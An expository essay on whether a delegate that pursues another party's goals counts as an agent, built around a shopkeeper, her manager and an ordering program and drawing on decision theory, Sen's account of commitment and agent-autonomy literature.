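# Whether an agent that optimises another agent's goals is still an agent

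## What it means to optimise another agent's goals

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent is, loosely, something that pursues goals. Agents often act for somebody else. For example, a solicitor sells a client's house, and trading software buys shares for a pension fund. Such a go-between might be an agent in its own right, part of whoever it serves, or only a tool. Writers disagree about which, partly because they mean different things by "agent".

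Suppose Ada owns a shop and wants it to make a profit. She could order stock by a fixed formula, such as ordering 50 more bags of flour when fewer than 20 remain. She could hire a manager, Ben, and leave the ordering to his judgement. Or she could install a program that forecasts sales, estimates the profit from each possible order, and places the one with the highest estimate. Ada is an agent if anything is, but it is harder to say which of the formula, Ben and the program are agents too.

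Ben seems clearly to be an agent, and the formula seems clearly not to be. The program is harder to classify because it plans much as Ben does, but every plan aims at a goal that was originally Ada's. The orders alone don't settle the question, since in an ordinary month all three might order the same flour on the same days. Their orders differ when something unusual happens. If a street festival is about to double the demand for bread, the program orders early, provided its forecasts include the festival. Ben orders early if he hears about it and cares. The formula orders nothing until the stock falls below 20.

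The principal is the party whose goals someone or something else serves, in this case Ada. The delegate is whatever pursues those goals for her, which may or may not be an agent. A subroutine is a part that runs when something calls it and returns a result, but does not control whether or why it runs. A component is any part of a larger agent, whether or not it is an agent itself. If Ada runs her formula in a spreadsheet each evening, the formula is a plain subroutine.

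### Two senses of "agent"

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared about ten definitions from software research and traced them to two everyday uses of the word "agent": one who acts or can act, and one who acts in place of another with permission, as an estate agent does. Both uses appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, which describes Hobbes's citizens as hiring an agent, a government, to punish promise-breakers, and later defines an economic agent as an entity with preferences. Readers of that entry are unlikely to confuse the two because the context makes clear which is meant.

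In Ada's shop, the context does not show which sense of "agent" is meant, so two reasonable-sounding arguments reach conclusions that only appear to conflict. One is that the program acts for Ada, and whatever acts for Ada is her agent, so the shop has a second agent. The other is that an agent pursues goals of its own, and the program has only Ada's, so the shop has no second agent. The first argument uses "agent" in the sense of an estate agent, who acts for someone else, and the second uses it in the sense of a being that acts for itself. The remaining question is whether a thing that acts for another is also an agent in its own right and, if so, whether it is a different agent from its principal.

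Franklin and Graesser note briefly that whoever acts in place of another also acts, so being an agent in the sense of "one who acts for another" requires being an agent in the sense of "one who acts". They define only the latter. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, treat acting for another as the defining sense. They criticise an earlier paper for quoting the *Concise Oxford Dictionary* on the agent as one who exerts power or produces an effect, but leaving out the dictionary's second sense, "one who acts for another". Their example is a cup, which is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee and only an object when it is not in use.

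A cup of coffee serves a purpose without doing anything. If it is an agent in the second sense, then something can be an agent in that sense without being one in the first, and calling the program "Ada's agent" doesn't settle whether it acts at all. Franklin and Graesser could reply that being useful is not enough to count as acting, and that the dictionary does say "acts". That reply would save their inference, but one would then have to show that the program acts before calling it an agent in either sense.

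Ada's formula is harder to classify than it looked. Franklin and Graesser define an agent, roughly, as a system that senses and acts on its surroundings over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so as to affect what it senses next. They count a thermostat as an agent but not a payroll program, because the program's output does not normally affect what it takes in later, and because it runs once and then lies dormant until the next call. Ada's spreadsheet resembles the payroll program. But if she connected the same formula to a sensor on the flour shelf and to the supplier's order line, and let it run day and night, each order would change the stock count that the formula reads next. The formula would then resemble the thermostat, even though its arithmetic would be the same.

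The planning program also has a borderline version, which could print the best order and leave Ada to send it. *advanced nonagent*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a planner of this sort, whose output would do the most good if its human operators carried it out. The planner does not estimate how likely they are to do so, or try to make it more likely. The entry suggests the name "nonagent" or "pseudoagent" for programs that perform only some of an agent's activities, however capable they are.

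### Utility functions

To optimise a goal is to choose the available action that best achieves it. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual measure of what is best is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent's choices maximise expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

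John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in the 1940s how to derive such numbers from preferences. Their theorem concerns lotteries, meaning any options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets out the conditions in a form close to this one, for any lotteries L, M and N:

1. Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, or M to L, or is indifferent between them.
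2. Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
4. Independence: if one mixes L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, the agent's preference between them stays as it was.

Stefánsson adds a condition, which other presentations often leave unstated, that only the overall probability of each outcome matters, not the number of stages in the gamble. An agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility, EU = Σ pₖ·u(Oₖ), where pₖ is the probability of outcome Oₖ. The function is unique up to scale and origin, so any function u′ = a + b·u, with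 b above zero, represents the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures.

Suppose Ada's weekly profit can be £100, £600 or £1,000. We set her utilities for the extremes at u(£100) = 0 and u(£1,000) = 1. To place £600 on this scale, we find the gamble between the extremes that Ada considers exactly as good as £600 for sure. If she names a 75% chance of £1,000 and a 25% chance of £100, then u(£600) = 0.75.

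| Order | Possible results | Expected profit | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% chance of £600, 10% chance of £100 | £550 | 0.675 |
| Large | 60% chance of £1,000, 40% chance of £100 | £640 | 0.600 |

Ada prefers the small order, although the large one earns £90 more on average. Rescaling her utilities with u′ = 20 + 100·u gives expected utilities of 87.5 for the small order and 80 for the large one, so the ranking is the same. A program that maximises her average profit would place the large order, against her wishes. To optimise her goal exactly, the program must take into account her attitude to risk as well as her liking for money.

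The conditions govern how preferences fit together, not where they came from or whom they concern. Thoma writes in *Decision Theory* that expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but prescribes nothing about the content of an agent's ends. She notes that if utility meant one's own pleasure, it could never be rational to give up some of that pleasure to make somebody else happier. Modern writers therefore tend to treat utility either as the strength of a desire, which may well be a desire for another's happiness, or as only a numerical description of preferences. *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, similarly cautions that calling an agent "self-interested" means only that it acts on its own description of the states of the world it likes.

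So a preference for money in Ada's till is as good a basis for a utility function as a preference for money in one's own. *Agent*, by Kaj_Sotala, Alex_Altair and Ruby on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a definition on which a rational agent has a utility function, forms beliefs about its environment and takes the action that maximises its utility. The program meets this definition because it consistently picks the order with the highest expected score. The *Game Theory* entry reports a broader usage, going back to the economist Paul Samuelson, in which an economic agent is any entity that one can accurately describe as maximising a utility function. A bee or a country may qualify, and so might Ada's formula, for as long as its orders fit some such description.

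Ada's own choices may fit a utility function less well than the program's do. Stefánsson describes a pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais identified. Offered a certain £2,400 or a 33-in-34 chance of £2,500, many people take the certain sum. Offered a 34% chance of £2,400 or a 33% chance of £2,500, they choose the chance of £2,500. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 66% chance of nothing, so these people violate independence, and no utility function over sums of money represents their choices. (Some theorists restore a utility function by counting disappointment as part of the outcome.) If being an agent only required having a utility function, a program could be a better example of an agent than the shopkeeper it works for. This is a reason to doubt that the theorem alone can settle who is an agent. The theorem also doesn't explain the word "own" in "its own description".

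The theorem does make precise what it means for two parties to have the same goal. Ada and the program have the same utility function when they rank every lottery alike, so that one party's numbers are a rescaling of the other's. They don't have to attach equal numbers to a £600 week, because scale and origin are arbitrary. *Multiagent Framework*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, calls agents that share a utility function fully cooperative.

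### Pay, copying and deference

A delegate can serve Ada's goal without sharing it. Ben works for pay. Suppose he earns £500 a week plus 5% of the profit, and an extra hour in the stockroom on Saturday would bring Ada £40. His share would be £2, so he goes home. Ben's utility function covers his income, his free time and perhaps his pride in the job, and Ada's profit enters it mainly because his contract ties his pay to it. In Luck and d'Inverno's model, autonomous agents help another agent only when doing so is to their own motivational advantage. Economists call the difficulty of writing contracts for people like Ben the principal-agent problem. "Agent" has the second dictionary sense here, but the problem arises because Ben is also an agent in the first sense.

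The program draws no wage and maximises Ada's profit because its designer wrote that goal into it. It therefore holds a copied goal, meaning the principal's goal as it stood at one time. It copies Ada's ranking of states of the world, in which states where Ada's shop does well rank higher. A program that copied the thought "I want my shop to make money" word for word, and applied it to itself, would pursue profit for its own shop and compete with Ada. The copied goal also stays the same if Ada later decides, for instance, to buy from local mills at some cost to her profit.

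A different program might have a deferring goal, which is to do whatever Ada wants. It would pursue profit only while she wanted profit, and it would have to learn what she wanted by asking her or watching what she does. If uₜ is Ada's utility function at time t, a delegate with a copy of her goal made at time 0 keeps maximising u₀, while a deferring delegate maximises its best estimate of uₜ. The two delegates place identical orders as long as Ada's goal does not change and both know what it is.

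None of these relations is specific to people or to programs. Ben might be Ada's brother and want the shop to prosper for her sake, and somebody could write a program that works for its own rewards. The reorder formula does not clearly fit any of the three relations. Ada had profit in mind when she chose the numbers 20 and 50, but nothing in the formula represents profit. Luck and d'Inverno would still ascribe a goal to it, since they allow a goal to be implicit in a system's design.

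There are four views on what decides whether the delegate is an agent. On the first, a goal belongs to whoever pursues it, so the program has the goal of maximising Ada's profit in the same sense as she does. On the second, an agent must generate goals of its own and adopt other people's only by choice. On the third, the answer depends on control, and above all on whether Ada keeps the right to revoke or override what the delegate does for her. On the fourth, Ada and the delegate form a single agent because they share a goal. Supporters of these views also have to settle whether copying Ada's goals differs in a way that matters from deferring to her, and whether she might do better with a delegate whose goals are not hers. They must also decide whether the number of agents depends on how an observer describes the system, and what test could distinguish a delegate from a subroutine.

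## The view that a goal belongs to whoever pursues it

On this view, a delegate that acts on Ada's goal has made the goal its own. Suppose Ben telephones the flour supplier because he wants the shop to make a profit. If nobody answers, he tries another supplier, and if the second one charges too much, he orders less. We explain these actions by saying that Ben has a goal and uses it to choose what to do. The goal came from Ada, but it is now Ben's own, just as a woman's love of chess is her own even if she learned it from her father.

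The first premise of the argument is that whoever acts intentionally has a goal that guides the action. The second is that having a goal is nothing more than choosing one's actions by it. So a delegate that acts intentionally on Ada's goal has that goal, and is an agent in full. The argument does not show that the planning program acts intentionally, only that if it does, Ada's having had the goal first is no reason to deny that it is an agent.

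Most philosophers would accept some version of this view. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, says that on the dominant understanding of agency, an agent just is a being that acts to achieve its goals. It matters as much that the goals are the agent's own as that it has goals. A being that never acted towards its own goals would seem robotic or slavish to her. Supporters of the view can agree, and add that even the most obedient employee has at least one goal of his own, to do as he is told.

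The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejects the second premise. He holds that people sometimes act on goals that are not their own and are still agents when they do.

### Sen on self-interest and commitment

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) begins with the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 claim that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. Edgeworth did not believe this of people in general, but he thought it close enough to the truth in war and trade. Sen objects that Edgeworth considered only one alternative to egoism, that people act for the good of everybody. People also act for their families, friends, local communities and social classes, and Ben might act for the shop.

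Sen later divided the assumption of self-interest into three parts, which Cudd defines as follows:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption.
- Self-welfare goal: a person's goal is to maximise the expected value of her own welfare.
- Self-goal choice: a person chooses whatever best achieves her own goals, irrespective of other people's goals.

The first part concerns what is good for a person, the second what she aims at, and the third how she chooses given those aims. Ben's extra hour on Saturday, which would bring Ada £40 and him only £2, shows how the three can differ. Suppose that this time he stays.

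| Why Ben stays | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| He expects Ada to notice and raise his pay | None |
| Ada's success makes him happy | Self-centred welfare |
| He has come to want the shop to succeed, even at a cost to himself | Self-welfare goal |
| He lets Ada's goal take the place of his own while he is at work | Self-goal choice |

Sen calls the second motive sympathy, which is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare. The last two are kinds of commitment. A committed person acts for the sake of a promise, a principle or a group, and need not expect to benefit. Sen's examples, as Cudd lists them, include voting, telling the truth, paying towards public goods and fiduciary responsibility, which is the duty of someone who manages another person's affairs.

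A trustee who manages a child's inheritance may think that the child already has plenty of money and that the local hospital needs it more. But she still ranks investments by what they will do for the child. It is natural to say that she acts as if the child's interests were her goal, although she herself would like the hospital to be richer.

Sen developed the idea of "as if" goals through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than they could have been. Suppose Ben and a colleague, Cleo, each decide separately whether to tidy the stockroom one evening. Tidying takes £6 worth of effort from the person who does it, and each person's tidying later saves Ben and Cleo £4 worth of effort each. The table gives Ben's net gain first and Cleo's second.

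| | Cleo tidies | Cleo goes home |
|---|---|---|
| Ben tidies | £2, £2 | −£2, £4 |
| Ben goes home | £4, −£2 | £0, £0 |

Ben and Cleo are each £2 better off going home, whatever the other does. So both go home and gain nothing, when they could have had £2 each by staying to tidy. Now suppose each acts as if they most wanted to tidy together, but would rather go home than tidy alone. If each expects the other to tidy, both stay, and both are better off by their real preferences.

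Ben then has two rankings of the four outcomes, his real one and the one he acts on. Sen proposed that people also have meta-rankings, which are rankings of rankings. Ben might rank "act as if I cared about us both tidying" above "act on my own comfort". Sen concludes in *Rational Fools* that a single preference ranking is too simple to describe commitment. The "rational fool" of the title is someone who uses one ranking for everything.

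The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that Sen had not explained why it is rational to act on goals that are not one's own. Cudd answers that in the prisoner's dilemma, people who do so achieve more of what they really want. This is true of Ben and Cleo together, but it gives Ben alone no reason to stay. His gain comes from Cleo's tidying, and if she tidies anyway, he gets £4 by going home. Sen therefore needs a reason that does not come from Ben's own goals.

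*Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005) argues that living in a society gives people reasons to consider the goals of others, and that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish. Such a rule may limit the means a person uses. For example, Ben might refuse to read a private letter that Ada left in the stockroom, even if reading it would help him achieve all his goals.

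### Pettit's reply

The philosopher Philip Pettit replied to Sen in 2005. As Cudd reports, he distinguished two things Sen might mean by commitment. A goal-modifying commitment changes a person's own goals because she recognises the goals of others. A goal-displacing commitment leaves her goals unchanged, but the goals of another person or a group determine her choice instead. Only a goal-displacing commitment breaks the assumption of self-goal choice, and Pettit thinks the idea of such a commitment rests on a mistake about what agency is.

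The trustee is easy to redescribe in his terms. When she accepted the post, she kept her existing goals and acquired a new one, to manage the money well for the child. She still wants the hospital to have more, but she also wants to do her job properly, and this goal prevails when she chooses investments.

Cudd argues that Sen faces a dilemma. If the commitment that moves the trustee to invest comes from outside her, her investing does not express her own agency. If it comes from within her, it is one of her goals after all.

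In 1999 Sen defined an agent as someone who acts and brings about change, and whose achievements we can judge by her own values and objectives. Read literally, this requires her to have objectives of her own, but not to serve them with every action, so Sen can still count the trustee, who has some, as an agent. But if the goal of profit is still Ada's when her program pursues it, the program has no objectives of its own by which anyone could judge its achievements, and it is not an agent by Sen's definition. If Pettit is right, the program's one goal belongs to it, provided that it acts intentionally at all. So the two positions agree that the trustee is an agent, but can disagree about a delegate that has no other goals.

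Cudd tries to escape the dilemma with what she calls tacit commitments, which regulate what people do without their awareness. People in Kansas wear formal suits in 100-degree Fahrenheit summer heat, and many have never asked themselves why. On Cudd's account, the norm that guides them is not their goal, because they have never considered it. If they noticed the norm and endorsed it, it would become their own goal in the ordinary way. She concludes that being an agent means responding to norms, and that pursuing goals one has set oneself is only one way to do so.

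This doesn't help with the trustee, who knows exactly what she has undertaken and why. It also makes it harder to exclude Ada's reorder formula, which conforms to a rule it has never examined. Cudd would presumably say that the formula only fits a rule, whereas the people in suits have internalised one. That seems right, but we would then need to explain, without bringing in goals again, what it means to internalise a norm.

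### Schmid on shared goals

Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen differently in *Beyond Self-Goal Choice* (2005). According to the abstract that accompanies *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), he concedes that even a very altruistic or submissive person cannot pursue another individual's goal without making it her own. But he denies that all goals belong to individuals, since some are shared, and he gives two arguments that shared goals do not reduce to individual ones.

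The argument from "we-derivativeness" is roughly that each person's intention depends on what they intend to do together. Suppose Ada and her sister carry an oven up the stairs. Each intends to lift her end, but only as her part of carrying it together. We cannot build the shared goal out of their individual intentions, because those intentions already presuppose it.

The argument from normativity concerns what the two women owe each other. If the sister puts her end of the oven down halfway and goes off to lunch, Ada can complain that her sister has let her down. If two strangers merely happened to want the same oven upstairs, neither could make that complaint when the other lost interest. So a shared goal is more than a pair of matching individual goals.

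I find it easier to believe that shared goals are irreducible than that they rescue Sen.

Pettit could accept both arguments and reply that the sister still has a goal of her own, which is that she and Ada get the oven upstairs. As Cudd remarks, acting on a collective goal isn't mysterious if one takes the goal to be at least partly one's own. To show that Sen is right, Schmid needs a goal that guides the sister's lifting without also being hers as an individual, and the two arguments don't obviously provide one.

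Schmid's defence also covers fewer delegates than Sen's original claim did. If the child is a baby, the trustee and the child share no goal, although the trustee's was one of the clearest cases of commitment. A program with a copy of Ada's utility function has a goal that matches hers, but matching is what the argument from normativity shows to be insufficient. (Some theorists go further than Schmid's claim about goals and hold that people can reason as a team, each asking what "we" should do.)

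### What the two sides disagree about

The dispute is partly verbal, because "one's own goal" can mean a goal that guides what one does or a goal that one would have even without any duties to others. The trustee acts on her own goal only in the first sense. Sen and Pettit could agree on every fact about her, including that she would stop managing the money if a court released her from the post. Sen would say that she had then gone back to pursuing her own goals, while Pettit would say that her goal had been to do the job for as long as she held it.

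They also disagree about what can motivate a person to act. Pettit must assume that a promise, a rule or another person's wish motivates someone only by becoming one of her goals. Sen must assume that such things can motivate her directly, without changing her goals. Schmid accepts Pettit's premise for the goals of individuals, but must also assume that a group's goal can motivate its members without first becoming a separate goal of each.

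Sen's statements differ on whether a single ranking could account for everything a committed person does. Cudd notes that he wrote in 1986 that there might be no one thing that a reflective person maximises, all things considered. In 2001, replying to Anderson, he suggested that the framework of maximisation could be extended to cover commitments of every kind. If it can, finding a ranking that fits the trustee's choices would not show that the ranking is hers.

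### Revealed preference

Some economists treat a person's goals as her own by definition. In revealed preference theory, which began with Samuelson, a person who chooses x when she could have had y counts as preferring x to y. Her utility function is then only a numerical record of these preferences. So Ben maximises his own utility whether he stays on Saturday out of greed, affection or duty. Self-goal choice always holds, because his choices define his goals.

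In *Rational Fools*, Sen described this theory as an "enchanted world of definitions", where egoists, altruists and class-conscious militants all appear to maximise their own utility. He complained that the theory explains behaviour by preferences and then defines preferences by behaviour. He also objected that we can learn what people want from sources other than their choices, and that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's welfare is only one.

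The theory's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out choosing x over y on one occasion and y over x on another if both are available each time. Sen grants that observations could in principle refute this, but points out that they would be hard to make. If Ada eats fish on Monday and chicken on Tuesday, she may like variety, and if she changes her order after a year, her tastes may have changed. He guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but so far unfalsified, and some who thought it plainly false.

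Cudd retells an example of Sen's in which the axiom seems to fail for a good reason. Several people take turns to pick fruit from a basket of apples and mangoes. One prefers mangoes, and takes one while there are plenty. When only one mango is left and others have still to choose, she takes an apple, so as not to seem greedy. Her choices alone would suggest that she prefers each fruit to the other.

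We can remove the inconsistency by treating "a mango" and "the last mango" as different options. This repair is sensible because the difference matters to her. But we can tell that it matters only by knowing something about manners and her motives, and revealed preference theory was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary. Without that knowledge, we can't tell a sensible repair from an arbitrary one. We could just as well treat "a mango at 3.02" and "a mango at 3.05" as different options, and then no two choices would ever conflict.

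### The triviality objection

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a general form of this problem in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Shah starts from coherence arguments, a well-known type of argument for expected utility theory. They are meant to show that anyone who departs from the theory follows a dominated strategy, which means that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation is certain to do better. For example, suppose Ben would pay £1 to swap rye flour for white, £1 to swap white for spelt, and £1 to swap spelt for rye. After three swaps he has the rye he started with and is £3 poorer.

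But Ben has lost something only if he cares about the flour and money he ends up with. If he values the swapping itself, he got what he paid for. The theory allows this, because utilities can attach to whole histories of events as well as to final results. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Shah with the point that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence, because the agent could always have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

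Ada's formula, which orders 50 bags whenever fewer than 20 remain, shows how easy it is to construct such a function. Suppose its record for three days is as follows.

| Day | Bags in stock | Bags ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 30 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 15 | 50 |
| Wednesday | 48 | 0 |

Call this history h\*, and let U(h\*) = 1 and U(h) = 0 for every other history h. No other way of ordering could have made h\* more likely, so the formula maximises the expected value of U. The same method would give a utility function that the order line maximised even if it had been dead all week, and it gives one for a sack of flour on the shelf.

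This U doesn't specify what the formula would have done if the stock had been different on Tuesday. A second function does, by giving 1 to every history in which each order is the one the formula would place for that day's stock, and 0 to all the rest. The formula is then certain to score 1 whatever the customers do, and any delegate that might ever order differently has a lower expected score. So the objection still applies even if we know how the formula would behave in every possible circumstance.

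*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, reconstructs his argument in two premises.

 

All behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She claims that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Even if she is right about where such a force leads, we could not infer from it whether a particular delegate has a goal now.

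The objection refutes the idea that having a utility function is enough for having a goal. It weakens the argument about Ben and the flour supplier less, because that argument concerned a goal that guides what Ben does. A utility function that somebody works out on Wednesday evening did not guide Tuesday's order.

### Tying ownership to adjustment

Supporters of the view can answer Shah by defining guidance more exactly. They can first require that we describe the goal by its results, such as profit, without mentioning the delegate's own actions. Then they can ask whether the delegate changes its actions when the old ones would no longer achieve those results. The second utility function above shows why the first requirement matters. If the "goal" is to order as the formula orders, the formula counts as adjusting perfectly to any change, because whatever it orders is correct by definition.

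Suppose each bag of flour normally earns Ada £20 in profit. She has 25 bags in stock, and tomorrow's festival will raise demand from 15 bags to 30. The formula orders nothing because the stock is above 20, and the shop misses £100 of profit on the five bags it lacks. If the supplier then adds £25 to the price of a bag and Ada cannot raise her own prices, she loses £5 on every bag. The formula still orders 50 bags whenever the stock runs low, and each order loses her £250. The planning program orders before the festival if its forecasts include the festival, and it stops ordering when the price goes up.

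So the program pursues profit and the formula does not, though the formula may still have a more modest goal. If Ada connects it to a sensor and an order line, and damp ruins all but ten of the bags, it orders more. It adjusts to whatever empties the shelf, so one could fairly say that it pursues a stocked shelf. Anyone who bases ownership of a goal on adjustment has to accept that the formula owns this one, or else explain how much adjustment ownership requires.

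The same approach separates pursuing Ada's goal from serving it. Suppose Ada replaces Ben's share of the profit with a bonus for every loaf sold. If he starts selling loaves below cost, his goal was probably his pay, and he served Ada's goal only while doing so raised his pay. If he keeps prices the same and takes home less, he was pursuing her profit, and on this view her goal had become his too.

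A delegate may also fail to adjust because it doesn't know that anything has changed. If Ben orders no extra flour for a festival he hasn't heard of, we would not conclude that he doesn't care about profit. We have to compare what a delegate does with what would be best given its information, so we need some idea of what it believes. Researchers have proposed formal tests of adjustment that try to take this into account, but a revealed preference theorist who has to consider beliefs gives up the theory's main attraction, which is that it works from choices alone.

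## The view that an agent must generate its own goals

Two delegates can adjust to events in the same way but have acquired their goals differently. Ben might work for Ada's profit because he thought about it and decided to, while the planning program does so because its designer gave it that goal. Some writers think this difference determines whether a delegate is a full agent. They hold that a full agent generates its own goals and adopts other people's only by choice.

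The view has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, a delegate that generates none of its own goals is an agent but lacks autonomy, or self-government. In the stronger form, it is not an agent.

### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, defend the weaker form. They sort everything in the world into three levels, each of which includes the next:

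- An object is anything with a set of actions it can perform and a set of attributes, which are perceivable features.
- An agent is an object together with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to be achieved.
- An autonomous agent is an agent together with at least one motivation. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead the agent to form goals or take them on, and that also influences how its attempts to achieve them turn out.

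On these definitions, a cup of coffee is the drinker's agent because it serves the drinker's goal of storing the coffee. Luck and d'Inverno claim only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it has one. A rock likewise becomes an agent when a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs. People with different information can therefore disagree about whether something is an agent. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of tea on a café table will leave it if he thinks it is storing a customer's tea, but may clear it away if he thinks it serves nobody.

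If every agent got its goals from another agent, there would be no first agent to supply them. Luck and d'Inverno avoid this regress by requiring that some agents generate goals from their own motivations. Greed, their example of a motivation, does not describe a state of the world to bring about, but it can give rise to a goal that does, such as having robbed a bank.

In their companion paper on goal adoption, Luck and d'Inverno call an object without goals a neutral object and an agent without motivations a server agent. Ada's shop has examples of both.

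| Kind | Has goals | Has motivations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral object | No | No | An empty bin in the stockroom |
| Server agent | Yes | No | The same bin when it holds Ada's flour |
| Autonomous agent | Yes | Yes | Ben |

Ada gets each kind to serve her goals in a different way. She turns an empty bin into a server agent by putting flour in it. If Ben is already using the bin to prop the door open, she can persuade him to give it up, find a way for it to serve both purposes, or take it and risk a quarrel. She has to negotiate to get Ben himself to adopt a goal, because he will adopt it only if no other goal he knows of would do more for his motivations.

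Luck and d'Inverno also discuss computer programs. A program satisfies goals, but it can rarely change them independently of its programmer, and it has no motivations from which to generate new ones. They conclude that programs of this kind are agents, but that only their programmers are autonomous. On their account Ada's planning program is certainly an agent, but this tells us little about it, since the flour bin is an agent too. To find out whether the program is more like Ben or the bin, we have to ask whether it is autonomous.

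That is hard to answer, because their main example of an autonomous machine is rather similar to the program. It is a robot with three motivations, which they call achievement (fixing tyres onto cars on a production line), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally generates the goal of attaching a tyre. It may replace that goal with recharging when its power runs low, and it can generate the goal of pausing when it is about to overheat. They count the robot as autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its surroundings and nobody imposes them.

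But somebody presumably gave the production-line robot its motivation to fix tyres. If a designer may supply an autonomous agent's motivations, we could call Ada's program autonomous too. Making as much profit as possible is more like a motivation such as greed than a particular state of affairs, and it leads the program to generate particular goals, such as having 70 bags of flour on the shelf by Friday. Whether the program is a server agent or an autonomous agent then depends on whether we list profit as a goal or as a motivation, even though its code and its orders are the same.

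Luck and d'Inverno could reply that motivations must be "non-derivative", and that the program's concern for profit derives from Ada's. But by the same reasoning, the robot's concern for tyres derives from the car manufacturer's, so the robot isn't autonomous either.

Their account of how goals arise doesn't help distinguish the two machines. In the companion paper, an autonomous agent keeps a store of known goals. It scores each possible set by how much achieving that set would serve the agent's motivations, given the goals it already has, and adds the set with the highest score. Suppose the robot's battery is nearly flat, and recharging scores 8, fitting another tyre 3 and pausing 1. If it can add only one goal, it adds recharging. This is closer to selecting a goal than to inventing one, and the planning program does much the same when it scores possible orders and places the best.

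In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe distinguish generating one's own goals from independence, the ability to achieve goals without help or intervention, which researchers also call autonomy. A manager who needs a supplier, a van driver and Ada's signature to get anything done has little independence, but he may still have thought of every project himself. Luck and his colleagues treat independence as a matter of degree and goal generation as all or nothing, though they add that this ignores the possibility that goal generation might also come in degrees. That possibility seems worth taking seriously, because the tyre robot generates its goals from moment to moment but not the motivations behind them.

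### Castelfranchi on goal autonomy

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi thinks autonomy is always a relation. An agent is autonomous from somebody or something, in a certain context and for a certain goal. Ben may be autonomous from Ada when he arranges the shelves but not when he sets prices.

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. Executive autonomy concerns how an agent carries out a goal. The planning program has plenty of it, since Ada leaves all the ordering to it. Motivational autonomy, or goal autonomy, concerns which goals the agent has in the first place. His conditions for it come to roughly these four:

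1. The agent has goals of its own, which do not derive from anybody else's will.
2. It adopts another agent's goal only by choice, when it sees this as a way to achieve some goal of its own.
3. Others cannot change its goals directly, but only by changing what it believes.
4. Others cannot change its beliefs directly either, because it first checks, for example, whether a new belief is credible.

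Castelfranchi says these conditions give an agent a "double filter" against influence. If Ada wants Ben to order rye flour, she might tell him that customers keep asking for it. Ben first decides whether to believe her, and then whether rye flour is worth ordering given what he wants. Promises and threats work only on the decision about goals. Ada can get Ben to come in on Saturday by paying him £50, but the same offer wouldn't make him believe that damp flour is dry, though he might say he believed it to get the money.

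Ben meets all four conditions. The program meets none of them, because its one goal came from other people, it never chose to adopt that goal, and Ada's technician can rewrite both the goal and the stock figures. But the conditions concern two separate matters. Suppose that the technician retires and nobody else can get into the code or the records. The program's goal and stock figures are now as safe from direct interference as Ben's, so it comes close to meeting the third and fourth conditions. Its goal still came from where it always did, so it fails the first two. (Whether protection from interference matters more than origin is a question about control.)

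How can another person's goal come to regulate an autonomous agent at all? Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, answers with a definition of goal adoption. Agent x adopts the goal p from agent y when x believes that y has the goal p, and x comes to have the goal p because of this belief. In his notation:

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

"R-Goal" stands for a relativised goal, which x holds only while x holds the belief in the last bracket. If Ben orders rye flour only because he thinks Ada wants it, he will stop ordering it when he learns she has changed her mind.

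Castelfranchi adds that an adopted goal sits in the middle of a larger structure. At the top is a motive, which may be selfish or not. Below it is the goal that y should get what y wants, then the adopted goal itself, and finally the intention to do something about it. Ben wants to keep his job, so he wants Ada to have what she wants, so he wants rye flour on the shelf, so he telephones the supplier. The motive at the top gives three kinds of adoption:

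- Adoption is terminal, or altruistic, if Ben wants Ada to have her rye flour for no further benefit to himself. Castelfranchi thinks this is rare.
- It is instrumental if Ben expects something in return. Castelfranchi quotes Adam Smith's remark that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest.
- It is cooperative if Ben and Ada depend on each other for one and the same goal, such as winning a prize for the best bakery in town.

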